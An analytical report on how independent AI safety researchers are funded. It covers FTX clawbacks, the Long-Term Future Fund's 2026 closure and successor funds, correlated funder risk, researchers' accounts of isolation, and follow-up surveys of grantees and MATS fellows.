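People who had received FTX money before the collapse might have to return it. In an American bankruptcy, the company's new managers can try to recover some payments made in the 90 days before it filed. They can also try to recover certain transfers made in the two years before it filed, including gifts made while the company was insolvent. The Future Fund had existed for less than a year, so all its grants fell within the two-year period.

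FTX's new managers first asked recipients to return the money voluntarily. The alternative was court action, with interest running from the day the action began, according to the press release quoted in *Process for returning FTX funds announced*. One commenter there pointed out that waiting would add no interest until then, and advised seeing a lawyer if the grant was large enough. For a small grant, legal fees could use up much of the sum in dispute. A grantee who had already paid rent and income tax out of the money might not have been able to return it all.

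The lawyers went after the largest donations first and worked down. According to *FTX examiner report*, a forum post about an official investigation of the bankruptcy, investigators had listed more than 1,200 charitable donations, and FTX's new managers had recovered about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court. The average was up to $1.4 million per nonprofit, far more than one person's stipend. The lawyers had concluded that pursuing the smallest donations would probably cost more than it brought in. Even so, the post's author knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received letters demanding repayment.

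Demand letters cost little to send, and an individual couldn't tell whether a lawsuit would follow. The deadline for suing in the United States passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. Neither a demand letter nor negotiations over one extended it. A commenter thought recipients in other countries might still face claims under their own laws. Someone who received a six-month grant in mid-2022 could therefore have spent the two years after the bankruptcy not knowing whether they could keep the money.

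### The LTFF closes while other funding grows

The LTFF still had about $3.7 million when it closed in 2026, so the closure had little to do with a lack of money. Parikh gave his reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, and noted that the other managers might not share all of them. Several other funders were by then making large numbers of AI safety grants, so the LTFF filled less of a gap than in 2017. He and his colleagues also had other work they thought was more valuable. Some of the grants he liked best, including those to individuals, were legally awkward for CEA.

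His most interesting reason was that assessing hundreds of small grants takes dedicated staff, but full-time grantmakers lose touch with research and with the difficulty of building an organisation, so they become less able to recognise a good idea that nobody else likes. The LTFF had relied on people who assessed grants alongside other work. They had the judgement Parikh wanted, but the arrangement also led to the slow replies that Bergal described in 2023. In 2026 these experienced part-timers decided to stop, although small grants to unproven researchers need both part-time and full-time evaluators.

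They set aside three-quarters of the balance, about $2.8 million, for existing applications and other projects they chose themselves. About $2 million of this was to go through Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new platform, leaving roughly $0.8 million for grants made the old way. The remaining quarter, about $0.9 million, went to start the Transformative AI Fund. Lightcone waived its fees on the LTFF's contribution to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter replied that the fees were less of a problem than the small size of the field, where the people choosing grants were often friends or former colleagues of the recipients.

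Applicants with a decision pending still had some chance of funding. The LTFF's managers copied almost all of the applications they had permission to share into Lightcone Commons, so those applicants didn't have to write new ones. Applicants also remained eligible for the money the LTFF was still giving out itself.

People coming up for renewal lost their good standing with the LTFF, which an application form can't convey. Parikh wouldn't pass on the fund's name because he saw its record as the product of particular people's judgement, and a grantee's standing depended on the same people. Habryka, for example, had come to value Alexander Turner's work over several grants, although he disagreed with the direction of the research. A new manager starts with the published results and the references.

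It is hard to estimate how much money individuals lost through the closure, because the LTFF had already shrunk. Its public database lists 20 grants for all of 2025, about as many as it made in a typical month of 2022. Comparing the successors with the fund at its largest would therefore overstate the loss.

### The successors

The Transformative AI Fund opened with about $1 million, enough for about 20 grants of $50,000, and hoped to raise much more. EA Funds gives it a full-time team led by Lowe Lundin, who previously ran AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. Individuals can apply at any time. According to the announcement, applicants who can't get money soon enough may choose a doctorate or a safer job instead. EA Funds promised to publish figures on the fund's speed and grants in a first quarterly report before the end of 2026.

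EA Funds tells donors that the new fund is needed because the field has plenty of fellowships, courses and grants for learning new skills, but too few new organisations. It expects far more donations as AI makes people rich, and thinks organisations will have to absorb most of the money because they can hire people and run projects. An individual who wants to start something fits this argument, and so has a good chance of being considered seriously. One who wants to spend another year alone on a theory of agents is also eligible, but doesn't fit the argument, and so has less reason to be hopeful.

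Lightcone Commons is much larger. Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them, and donors can rank both projects and evaluators. If two donors both choose a project, the one with twice the budget pays twice as much of its cost. An individual can reach all the donors with one application and doesn't need their own charity. If the work counts as charitable, Lightcone arranges for a registered charity to handle the grant. Habryka warned that sending money to people in Russia or India was nearly impossible.

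Applications for the first round closed on 23 August 2026, with decisions due around 23 October. By November, Lightcone Commons had decided which projects to fund. The launch terms reserve no share of the money for individuals, who compete for it with charities and companies.

The way evaluators are paid may also discourage them from recommending grants to individuals. Evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money that donors allocate on their advice, or $20,000 on $1 million. The fee is the same whether the $1 million goes to one organisation or to twenty people with $50,000 each, but twenty people take far longer to assess. Habryka believes many of the most effective grants are small, and evaluators who agree may do the extra work anyway.

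Timing is a clearer problem. Lightcone Commons plans a round every three months and takes two months to decide after each deadline. Someone who applied the day after the August deadline could expect an answer around 23 January 2027. Donors then have up to two months to pay. The money can therefore take up to seven months to arrive after someone applies, which is longer than the typical LTFF grant lasted.

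The platform's remedy is to let donors give trusted people a budget for immediate grants. If one of them sends a researcher $10,000 and the next round awards the researcher $40,000, the first $10,000 of the award refills that budget and the researcher receives the remaining $30,000. This amounts to bridge funding, which supports a researcher between grants. It helps researchers who know, or happen to be noticed by, someone with a budget.

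A smaller effort, the public funding-proposal database grantmaking.ai, opened the same summer with a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000. Individuals could apply without a legal entity. The organisers aimed to decide within weeks, and they set aside $100,000 for the most useful commenters to give away. At the LTFF's typical rate of about $100,000 a year, the largest grant would fund six months of work and the smallest less than three weeks. Applications were mostly public, so refusals could be public too.

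### When two funders behave like one

By late 2026 a researcher could apply to more funders than in 2022. This helps less if the funders refuse the same people at the same time.

Suppose a researcher has two funders, each with an 80 per cent chance of renewing. If their decisions are independent, both refuse with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the chance of at least one renewal is 0.96. On six-month grants, lasting two years takes three renewals, so a second funder raises the chance from 51 per cent (0.8³) to 88 per cent (0.96³), provided that one grant is enough to live on and both funders stay available. If the two always decide alike, the second adds nothing and the chance of renewal stays at 0.8. Most cases lie in between. If the two decisions have a correlation of ρ, both funders refuse with probability 0.04 + 0.16ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one renewal is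 0.88, so the second funder adds half as much as an independent one would.

Funders can make similar decisions because they rely on the same person's judgement. Parikh runs the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, evaluates grants for Lightcone Commons and advises the Transformative AI Fund. He doesn't make the Transformative AI Fund's decisions, and Lightcone Commons has several other evaluators with different views, but his opinion of a researcher's work still affects the researcher's chances of funding at all three.

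They can also depend on the same donors. Before the first round, Lightcone Commons expected about $24 million from eight sources: $10 million from Tallinn, about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, at least $5 million from two anonymous donors, about $2 million each from the LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, and $300,000 from two others. But Tallinn's contribution depended on the others providing $10 million between them, and they had pledged about $14.3 million. If Moskovitz had withdrawn, their total would have fallen to about $9.3 million. Unless someone gave more, the round could have lost Tallinn's $10 million as well as Moskovitz's $5 million.

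### What a fall in AI valuations would do

The donors also have a common source of wealth. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a forecast by Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The forecast depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public, which would let employees and early investors turn their holdings into cash. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth.

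Anthropic's shares have since begun trading, but this also means donors can see any losses every day. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen of Manifund asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. He suspected that Tallinn, Moskovitz and the employees who plan to give were all heavily exposed to AI. One person he consulted thought the chance of a crash was "not that low", and reported getting an estimate of 10 per cent from the AI model Claude.

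Even a 10 per cent chance of a crash changes the calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that one renewal in ten falls during a crash, when each funder renews only 20 per cent of its grantees. To keep the overall rate at 80 per cent, each must renew about 87 per cent in ordinary times. Suppose too that the funders decide independently of one another within each kind of period.

| | Ordinary times | Crash | Overall |
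|---|---|---|---|
| One funder renews | 87% | 20% | 80% |
| At least one of two funders renews | 98% | 36% | 92% |

The researcher still has a 92 per cent chance of getting a grant from at least one funder, but the chance that both refuse has doubled from 4 to 8 per cent, and four-fifths of those double refusals happen in a crash. A second funder protects the researcher well when one manager dislikes a proposal, but poorly when the market falls.

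Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2022. FTX's money disappeared, individual donors gave less as technology shares and cryptocurrency fell, and other organisations that had lost FTX grants were looking for replacement funding. The main counterexample is Tallinn's money for Lightspeed Grants, which arrived during the shortage.

One reply to Chen was that this might not matter much, because money could be worth much less after an AI crash. If valuations fall because progress has stalled, dangerous systems are further away and each month of alignment research is less urgent. This is a reasonable argument for a donor deciding how much to keep in reserve, but it depends on the cause of the crash. Chen's own example was a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a competitor's AI, in which case the donors would lose their money while AI systems kept improving. Even a real slowdown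 might make slow theoretical work more valuable, because that work would have more time to produce results.

The argument also doesn't help researchers, who still have to pay rent when AI companies lose value. Their usual fallback is a well-paid job in software or machine learning, but one of the people Chen consulted had talked to Anthropic employees who seemed to expect an AI slowdown to drag down the whole economy. In such a crash, researchers could lose their grants just as the companies that might have hired them were cutting staff.

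## What researchers themselves report

Some researchers like living on short grants very much. John Wentworth, a former data scientist who works on the theory of agents, wrote in late 2021, at 29, that he set his own research agenda and expected to make about $90,000 that year. A grant application took him about a day, and the answer typically came in about a month. He called it "an awesome job" and was writing to encourage others to try it.

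The one day spent on the application doesn't include the earlier work that made it easy to write. Wentworth advised newcomers to read widely, form a view of the field's main problems and publish their plans, with plenty of examples, before applying. He received his first grant about a year after quitting his job in late 2018, though he tried other things in between. He guessed that someone with his background and a clear aim would need only a few months.

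Wentworth was also an unusually strong applicant. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) reports a $35,000 grant for him to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is roughly the idea that different minds observing the same world will arrive at the same concepts. Four of the six managers gave his application the highest possible score. The fund's *December 2021* (2021) recommends another $50,000 for six months of research on whatever he chose. The managers passed this grant to a private funder because such open-ended work might fall outside what a charity could pay for. Money was plentiful at the time, and Wentworth told his readers that the fund complained of having too few good projects, which was no longer true a year later.

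### Refused with a job, and without one

Richard Möhn (2020), in *I'm leaving AI alignment*, describes a failed four-year attempt at alignment research. He had a bachelor's degree in computer science and lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, paid him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020, and Möhn settled on $5,000 a month. When the money ended, he applied to the LTFF and another fund, and both turned him down. He knew of no other promising funder and no alignment organisation that would hire him to work remotely.

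Möhn blamed only himself for the refusals that ended his funding. He wrote that his results had not been good enough to persuade Christiano to continue, and that he had not got to know people who could have convinced the fund managers of his potential. He also admitted to "dawdling", which he brought under control too late. He could have gone back to part-time paid work, filled the gaps in his knowledge and tried again, but after four years of doing what he thought he should do, he no longer wanted to.

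The LTFF also rejected Steven Byrnes's first application. Byrnes had been writing about alignment in his spare time for about a year, and the fund told him what was missing. He found the advice hard to follow with a full-time job and children. But his application circulated among funders, and a few months later one of them offered him a grant. Byrnes could wait because he still had a salary, whereas Möhn had given up his part-time job more than a year before his refusals.

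In May 2023, Nicholas Kross, a programmer with a computer science degree who wanted to do alignment research full time, described how hard it was to enter the field while keeping a job. Funders and employers wanted evidence of ability, and producing it took time and energy that Kross, who slept badly, didn't have after work. Kross also worried that publishing good ideas might help AI companies build more powerful systems, and wasn't sure that grants for trying out alignment research still existed. A guest manager of the LTFF replied that the fund was often keen to pay people to do this for about six months, and encouraged Kross to apply.

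A trial grant solves Kross's problem only for someone who can risk six months. Another person in the discussion, married with two children, ruled out grants of six to twelve months as far too insecure. People in this position don't apply, so they don't appear among a fund's rejections.

### Working alone

Several researchers found isolation harder than the shortage of money. Linch (2022), in *As an independent researcher, what are the biggest bottlenecks*, put the question to readers of the EA Forum. Four people described what had held them back most:

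- Nuño Sempere began his list with money. A long-term funding commitment "would have taken a weight off my back", he wrote.
- David Manheim agreed that longer funding mattered, but said that working alone was the biggest problem. He set up collaborations to stay motivated, and still lacked an institution to promote his work.
- Gavin Taylor, the grantee in Brazil, wanted someone detached enough to tell him how to approach an open question and when to change direction.
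- Ben Harack missed help with proofreading, formatting and graphics. He had tried hiring people for some of it, mostly without success.

Of the four volunteers, only Sempere put money first. A longer grant would have helped him directly, but it would not have given Taylor a supervisor. The sample is very small, and not all four worked on AI; Taylor's independent research was in physical virology. Taylor also noted that universities had never given him organised help with editing or graphics, though co-authors and supervisors had done some of it.

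James Lucassen worked both alone and among colleagues within a few months, so *Retrospective 12 [sic] months since MIRI* (2024) allows a rough comparison. He was a full-time contractor at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) until September 2023. He then worked alone to decide whether MIRI was right that other people's alignment research had no chance of working. He gave himself until the end of the month, but ignored the deadline and carried on for two more months while his productivity "slowly ground to a halt". He stopped wanting to talk to people because he was embarrassed by how little he had done.

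In January Lucassen joined ARENA, a machine learning course held in a shared office in London. He easily worked ten-hour days and enjoyed them. Explaining his half-formed ideas to the people around him helped him turn them into a research project, and a researcher from another organisation spent a weekend helping him build a first version. Being around other people clearly helped, but the course also gave him set tasks in place of a vast question that he had felt he had to answer at once, and he gives the relief from that pressure part of the credit. He later took a job at the Software Engineering Institute, a government-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

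Isolation also made it harder for Möhn to get funding. He lived far from the places where alignment researchers meet, did not want to move for family reasons, and had missed the best opportunities to travel. As a result, few people could vouch for him when he needed another grant. He tried to make up for the distance by running a remote writing group and a calendar of events, but neither saved his funding.

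Beginners also suffer from having nobody to tell them what is new or difficult. Jozdien, replying to a post on independent research, remembered trying to produce something original from the start without knowing enough to recognise it. Jozdien learned something from the attempt, but then became discouraged and put off further work for a long time. Deco, who was changing careers, wrote that learning by oneself could make the move feel impossible.

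In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* (2024), Jay Bailey reports that he got little done during his first MATS fellowship, even though he had an experienced supervisor. The projects were not ready when he arrived. He had applied to any mentor who seemed likely to take him, so he was not very excited by the work, and he spent much of his time on mathematics though his strength was engineering.

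At least six people, writing independently of one another, have complained of lacking colleagues and mentors, which makes this complaint better supported than most claims about solo work. It is harder to say how common the problem is. *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* (2026) cites a survey in which 32 per cent of people working on AI safety reported loneliness or isolation, 59 per cent reported burnout and 68 per cent had difficulty switching off from work. The published figures don't separate grantees from employees, who may be lonely too.

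### What short grants do to the research

In *Some advice on independent research* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn describes how he guesses a solo project usually goes. He had done independent research alongside his doctorate for about a year and had talked to many people who were considering it. In his account, a newcomer proposes a plausible idea and a funder approves it. The work starts well, then runs into larger obstacles than expected. The researcher reduces the scope, finds the smaller project still too ambitious, and picks out one part of the original question. The researcher makes some progress, but the grant is running out, so they publish an unfinished piece, get some kind comments and move on to something else, dissatisfied.

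In this description, the newcomer starts with a project that is too large, and the end of the grant affects how the project finishes more than which project the researcher chooses. Dan Braun, an interpretability researcher, thinks jobs and funding both push that choice towards modest aims, because an ambitious proposal usually has no good short-term milestones and is very hard to evaluate. He said he didn't know enough to judge whether grantmakers could easily fix this, but thought Coefficient Giving seemed to be trying. Neither he nor Hobbhahn names anyone who gave up a longer project to suit a six-month grant, so the claim rests on the impressions of two well-placed observers.

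Möhn felt pressure to produce results quickly, but it began in 2016, before he had any grant, because he wanted an alignment organisation to hire him. Two weeks after publishing his account, he added that trying to produce results quickly was probably his biggest strategic mistake, and that he should have spent the first years learning the basics of machine learning. By December he had changed his mind, writing that perhaps doing projects early was fine and the mistake was jumping between areas, so that he started from scratch every time. His case supports the view that insecure researchers hurry, though he was unsure how much harm it did.

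Established researchers have kept long projects going on short grants. Abram Demski, a theorist who lost his job at MIRI in 2024, wrote a paper on how an agent might reason about actions that change the agent itself, treating these as a special class of actions with known effects. In his next paper, he dropped that assumption and gave every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. According to *Understanding Trust project update* (2026), he secured grants and donations in 2025 for that year and the next, and by January 2026 he was raising money for 2027. Wentworth moved from a grant for one hypothesis to a grant for anything he liked. Funders knew both men's work well, so the two cases are weak evidence of how much freedom a beginner gets.

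Several researchers report losing time to applications, but the amounts vary widely. Wentworth's one day is less than 1 per cent of the working days in a six-month grant. Bailey spent days deciding how much money to request in his first application. He writes in *Reflections on my 5 month AI alignment upskilling grant* that he had few other grants to compare his with, and finally gave the fund three figures, equal to 50, 75 and 100 per cent of his pay as a contractor. Abram Demski reports in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he lost much of his research time in the first half of that year, partly to applying for grants and looking for jobs, and partly to MIRI's discussions about whether to keep his team.

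Waiting for a grant decision can do more damage than writing the application. AI Safety Support, a small organisation run by JJ Hepburn, ran out of money before the LTFF had decided on its application. By then Hepburn was burnt out and would not have wanted to keep running it even with full funding. According to *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, he learned only a few days after announcing the closure that the fund's own lack of money had caused the delay. He thought better communication would be easier to achieve than faster decisions.

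A grant can also keep someone on the wrong project. Bailey had already accepted six months' funding for interpretability research when he discovered, during a two-week trial, that he was not suited to it. He struggled to put in the hours, and only later realised that he didn't know how to begin. He and his collaborator, Joseph Bloom, then agreed that Bailey would take on engineering tasks while Bloom did the analysis. This made Bailey useful for the rest of the grant, and the UK government's AI task force later hired him to test models. Only Bailey describes being stuck in this way, and he doesn't mention asking the funder for permission to change projects.

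Möhn's project is the clearest case of one lost for lack of money. AI Safety Camp, where teams work on research projects, accepted him for 2020 and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he could not find funding for the three months it would take. Projects also end for good reasons. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025) describes several that its author tried and quickly dropped during a sabbatical, alongside others that produced useful work. So a list of abandoned projects would not by itself show that short grants waste research.

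### Should solo work be a lasting career?

Hobbhahn starts from an apparent paradox. Research organisations want to hire people who can set a good agenda, carry it out and notice mistakes without help, but anyone who can't do these things is unlikely to produce good research alone. This seems to leave very few people who should work independently.

He then lists exceptions. Solo work can suit a student with some research experience who wants to try a side project, a person between jobs, or someone who wants to work part time or stay in a particular place. It can also suit a researcher whose agenda no existing group has made a priority, such as Wentworth, his main example. But he thinks even these researchers should soon start mentoring others, because an agenda good enough to fund probably deserves more than one person's time. His main worry was that the field would send everyone into independent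 research whenever organisations had too few places. In 2023, after founding Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, he called solo work a temporary solution for a small group and argued for more organisations, though he acknowledged that having just started one made him biased.

Defenders of solo work think the field needs people who do not take direction from an organisation. Wentworth argued that alignment researchers had not yet agreed on how to frame their problems, so they needed newcomers who were not committed to existing groups' plans. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* adds that funding people outside the major companies supports "weirder" projects and voices independent of those companies. Braun considers some ambitious research worth the risk, including the study of agents and Byrnes's work on brain-like AI.

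Demski's case is the best evidence for the defenders. MIRI closed the team that studied the foundations of agency, and grants and donations let Demski continue the same kind of work. This doesn't show that the agenda deserved to survive, since organisations also turn down ideas because they are weak.

Byrnes and Möhn fit Hobbhahn's argument better. Byrnes wrote in a comment on Hobbhahn's post that he had worked independently because he didn't want to move to another city, and few if any of the organisations that might have hired him accepted remote workers. Möhn had the same difficulty in Japan. An organisation that hired remote workers might have suited either of them. Lucassen and Bailey both joined institutions and describe the move as an improvement, as one would expect if solo work is mainly a stage on the way to a job.

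The paradox is weaker than it looks because it depends on organisations having room for everyone they would like to hire. Hobbhahn himself wrote in 2023 that many more good candidates had applied to Apollo than it could employ. His claim that almost nobody with a family will take the risk is also too strong. Byrnes had children and took the risk once his first grant was secure.

The two sides disagree more about how many people are like Wentworth and Demski than about Wentworth and Demski themselves. Hobbhahn accepts that a researcher with a strong agenda and no suitable employer can reasonably stay independent, and the defenders' best examples fit this description. Judging by these accounts, a beginner who mainly lacks a job offer is better off treating a solo grant as a bridge to something else.

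Some independent researchers also get support from a programme. Roger Dearnaley, formerly a staff AI engineer, called himself an independent researcher in 2026 while based at Meridian Impact, an organisation in Cambridge. He spent the summer of 2025 at MATS and the summer of 2026 at PIBBSS, another research fellowship. He had colleagues and mentors for at least part of each year without taking a permanent job.

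### Who writes, and who doesn't

These researchers chose to write their accounts, often for a purpose. Wentworth was recruiting, and Demski was reporting to donors while asking for more money. Bailey wanted newcomers to see how badly things could go without being hopeless. Möhn's explanation of his own failure changed, which shows that even a candid author can be wrong about causes.

Most of them also belong to the same small community. Möhn in Japan and Taylor in Brazil both wrote in English on the EA Forum or LessWrong, another discussion site popular with people in the field. Researchers who speak little English or dislike posting about private difficulties are much less likely to leave a record. The accounts also come from different years, so the fall in funding after FTX collapsed may explain some of the contrast between Wentworth's ease and Kross's doubts.

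The largest gap in these accounts is people who left without explaining why. Bailey had planned to leave the field if he both failed to get a job and was refused funding twice, but he never had to. Most people who leave under a similar rule probably don't publish an essay afterwards. Some may have run out of money, while others may have found work they preferred, so their absence could make solo research look easier or harder than it is.

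## What follow-ups of grantees found

A follow-up can cover people who would never write about their own careers. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere followed up on grantees from two early LTFF rounds, November 2018 and April 2019. They had had at least two years to produce something. He briefly searched for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and rated how the project had gone.

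| Rating | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because he thought he had a conflict of interest.

### How many of the early grants succeeded

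Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 per cent, did as well as expected or better. They accounted for 41 per cent of the money. Six others left too little evidence to judge. Without those six, the share rises to 11 of 17, or 65 per cent. If all six went well, the share of the full 23 would be 74 per cent.

Sempere nevertheless called the outcome "a 30 to 40% success rate" and found it a little disappointing. He didn't show how he calculated this, and the share of money, 41 per cent, is just above that range. Dividing by all 28 grants, including the five he never rated, gives 39 per cent of the grants and 33 per cent of the money, both within the range. Either calculation counts a grant with no visible result as unsuccessful, which Sempere had reason to doubt. He first assumed that grantees with little online presence had produced nothing, but when he followed up on some of the grants he found work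 that was unpublished or hard to find.

Sempere told a reader that he had judged each grant by whether it did what the fund had hoped for, or something as valuable if the plan had changed. A modest project that worked could therefore score as well as an ambitious one. One reader noticed that six grants had done better than expected and six worse, and took this as a sign that the managers' expectations were about right. Another thought so many successes meant that the fund wasn't taking enough risk.

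The ratings can't settle that argument because they don't measure how large each success was. A fund that backs long shots can do very well with one success in ten if that success is big enough. Sempere's table would look the same if a single grant had produced nearly all the value.

His sample also includes much more than research grants. He published only two of his assessments in full, and neither is of a researcher. One is of Robert Miles, whose nine videos in the two years after a $39,000 grant averaged 107,000 views, compared with about 20,000 before. The other is of Vyacheslav Matyuhin, who received $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow and reported that the money had kept it open until 2020. In its April 2019 round, the Long-Term Future Fund also paid for a one-day biosecurity meeting and a two-year postdoctoral post in psychology at Harvard.

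Sempere kept the other assessments private, partly because a bad review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk and partly because he might be wrong, so nobody else can count how many of the independent researchers did well. He reported that individuals had done better than organisations, though there were few organisations to compare, and that most people pursuing a research direction had produced something. Those who hadn't seemed to have had vaguer plans, though he wondered whether he was calling the plans vague because they had failed.

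Only one of the grants paid someone to learn new skills. By 2022 the LTFF was making many grants of that kind, so his ratings are a poor guide to how a typical beginner from that year did.

He observed that people who had already done the kind of work they applied for did much better. He thought this pointed to a system in which people show they can do the work unpaid before they get paid for it. Such a system would probably raise a fund's success rate, but it would favour people who can afford to work for nothing. Nicholas Kross, who was too tired after his job to do unpaid research, would have had little chance.

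### Later evaluations of the fund

Nobody seems to have repeated Sempere's review for later grants. In *Review of Past Grants*, a 2024 EA Forum discussion, one commenter said they had searched two years earlier for published assessments of finished EA Funds grants and found none. When someone pointed to Sempere's review, the commenter replied that there was still very little, since he had covered only about two dozen grants from one fund. Those grants are less than 3 per cent of the roughly 820 that EA Funds counts over the LTFF's lifetime.

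The fund collected information privately, through progress reports that grantees sent every six months. But the managers looked back in detail mainly when someone applied again, so they probably knew least about the people whose funding had ended for good, and those people matter most for judging how precarious these grants are. One manager said in the same discussion that he was sad about the lack of public retrospectives, and that they would be among his first priorities if he had more time.

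Other participants proposed inexpensive ways to evaluate grants. One suggested sending every grantee a form that repeats the aims in their application and asks how much they achieved, with random checks to keep the answers honest. The commenter who had searched in 2022 didn't trust grantees to assess themselves and preferred an outsider, even one who only checked whether a project had taken place. Someone else estimated that $60,000 would pay a competent evaluator to review three years of grants in four to six months. That estimate assumed a grant budget of $1 million a year, enough for about 80 average grants over three years. The LTFF made that many in four months of 2022, so reviewing its busiest period would cost several times as much.

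An outsider would also find such a follow-up harder to do now than in 2021. Sempere relied on the managers' published reasons to know what each grant was supposed to achieve. Asya Bergal writes in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that she stopped requiring those detailed reports when applications overwhelmed the fund, and that she let grantees stay out of the public records. She thought this brought in better applications and was worth the loss of public information, which it may well have been.

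Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, did evaluate the LTFF as a whole. In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, it recommended the LTFF as a top-rated fund and gave it half the budget of its own fund for catastrophic risks. One of the main reasons was the quality of the LTFF's applicants. The evaluation was meant to find where the next donation would do the most good, not what happened to earlier grantees. The recommendation doesn't extend to the LTFF's successor, EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund, because that fund has new managers. Giving What We Can expects to evaluate the new fund in early 2027.

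### What fellows did next

Fellowships have kept better track of their alumni than the LTFF did of its grantees, and many of their alumni go on to solo work. In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed everyone from its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 people, or 46 per cent, replied. Of these, 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently and 49 per cent had jobs or internships in alignment or in AI control, which is research on keeping AI systems from causing harm even if they are misaligned.

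That adds up to 56 people, or 78 per cent of respondents, still working on the problem. The response rate implies about 157 alumni in all, so about 85 didn't reply. The true share could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of those 85 were still in the field, to 90 per cent, if all of them were. People who have left probably care less about answering a survey from their old fellowship, so the true share is likely to be below 78 per cent, by an unknown amount.

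In the same survey, 54 per cent of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64 per cent had accepted an offer, which amounts to at most 25 people, or about a third of all respondents. Among the rest, "independent" covers several situations. One alumnus had about ten project ideas to pursue and sounded happy with the arrangement. Another had spent years applying for safety jobs that fitted their circumstances. They had tried living on short grants in the meantime but found them too stressful.

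A smaller follow-up is more relevant here because most of the people in it had been living on short grants. After the main programme ended in spring 2024, 36 fellows stayed on for a four-month extension, from April to July. To join, they needed a mentor's support, a good research plan and their own funding, which generally came from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. MATS contacted them again about five months after the extension ended and heard from 18.

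| Situation in December 2024 | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% | 6 |
| Doctorate | 22% | 4 |
| No paid work found | 17% | 3 |
| Technical AI safety organisation | 6% | 1 |
| Learning skills in industry, outside AI safety | 6% | 1 |

The categories leave out three people. One may be the fellow who co-founded Decode Research, a new safety organisation. Elsewhere in the same retrospective, MATS says about 17 per cent found work at established organisations, which is three people instead of one and would account for the other two. MATS also describes its 57 per cent publication figure inconsistently, once as the share of published work that a conference accepted and once as the share of the whole cohort with a peer-reviewed paper.

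These errors are small, but they matter with only 18 people. Even if the 18 were a random sample, three without work would be compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 40 per cent. The sample wasn't random, and the bias could go either way, since people without work may be embarrassed to reply or may have more time to do so.

Sixteen fellows, mainly those based in the London office, answered a survey as the extension ended. Almost all gave joining an existing safety organisation as their first or second choice. Most of those considering independent research worried about how stable it would be. Five months later, independent research was the most common outcome, and several people were doing it while they looked for a permanent post. MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join a leading AI company and did so. One fellow got a technical job at such a company, but not in safety.

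So at least some of the researchers whom surveys count as independent are waiting for a job, which supports Marius Hobbhahn's view of solo work as a temporary solution. A survey taken on one date can't show how long they wait. Finding out would require contacting the same people every year and recording who was still on grants, who had been hired and who had stopped.

These fellows also had more help than most solo grantees. All of them met regularly with a research manager, and a little over half worked from an office in London or Berkeley. MATS still regarded the three without work as partly its own failure. It found that some had no backup plan and others lacked the technical skills or experience employers wanted. A solo grantee would usually have no research manager to notice these problems.

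The newest survey has less information on solo work than the older ones. MATS heard from 123 alumni in the third quarter of 2025, but its published analysis gives neither a response rate nor the share working independently. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply. The table by cohort covers 106 of the respondents. Its totals put about 95 per cent of them at an AI safety organisation and 81 per cent at a leading AI company, so either many people fall into both groups or the labels mean something other than a current employer. The accompanying text, however, gives the share at safety organisations as "50–80%+".

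In the same table, about three-quarters of respondents whose last cohort was one of the five earlier ones had received funding after MATS, compared with a quarter of those from the four later ones. The later cohorts had had less time to apply, and the analysis counts a missing answer as no funding. The LTFF was also making far fewer grants by 2025. It isn't possible to tell from these figures how much each of these factors contributed to the gap.

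MATS told applicants for its summer 2026 programme that about 80 per cent of its 446 alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. The 2024 figure was similar, at 78 per cent, but it came from fewer than half of the alumni surveyed, so it gives little independent support to a claim about all alumni.

The figure is much lower for AI Safety Camp, which is part time and online. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin combined survey answers with their own tracking of participants and estimated that 5 to 10 per cent plausibly become AI safety researchers. The camp commissioned the work from Arb Research, whose two directors were camp alumni, and the camp's organisers commented on a draft. If these connections made the estimate too high, the true share would be even lower.

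The two programmes admit different people, so the gap between their results doesn't show that one is ten times better at producing researchers. MATS has a demanding selection process, and many of the people it accepts would have entered the field anyway. The camp accepts beginners who want to find out whether research suits them, and some learn that it doesn't. The camp's estimate also covers participants in general, while the MATS surveys cover only those who answered. A beginner with a first small grant may have more in common with the camp's participants.

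### From a small grant to an organisation

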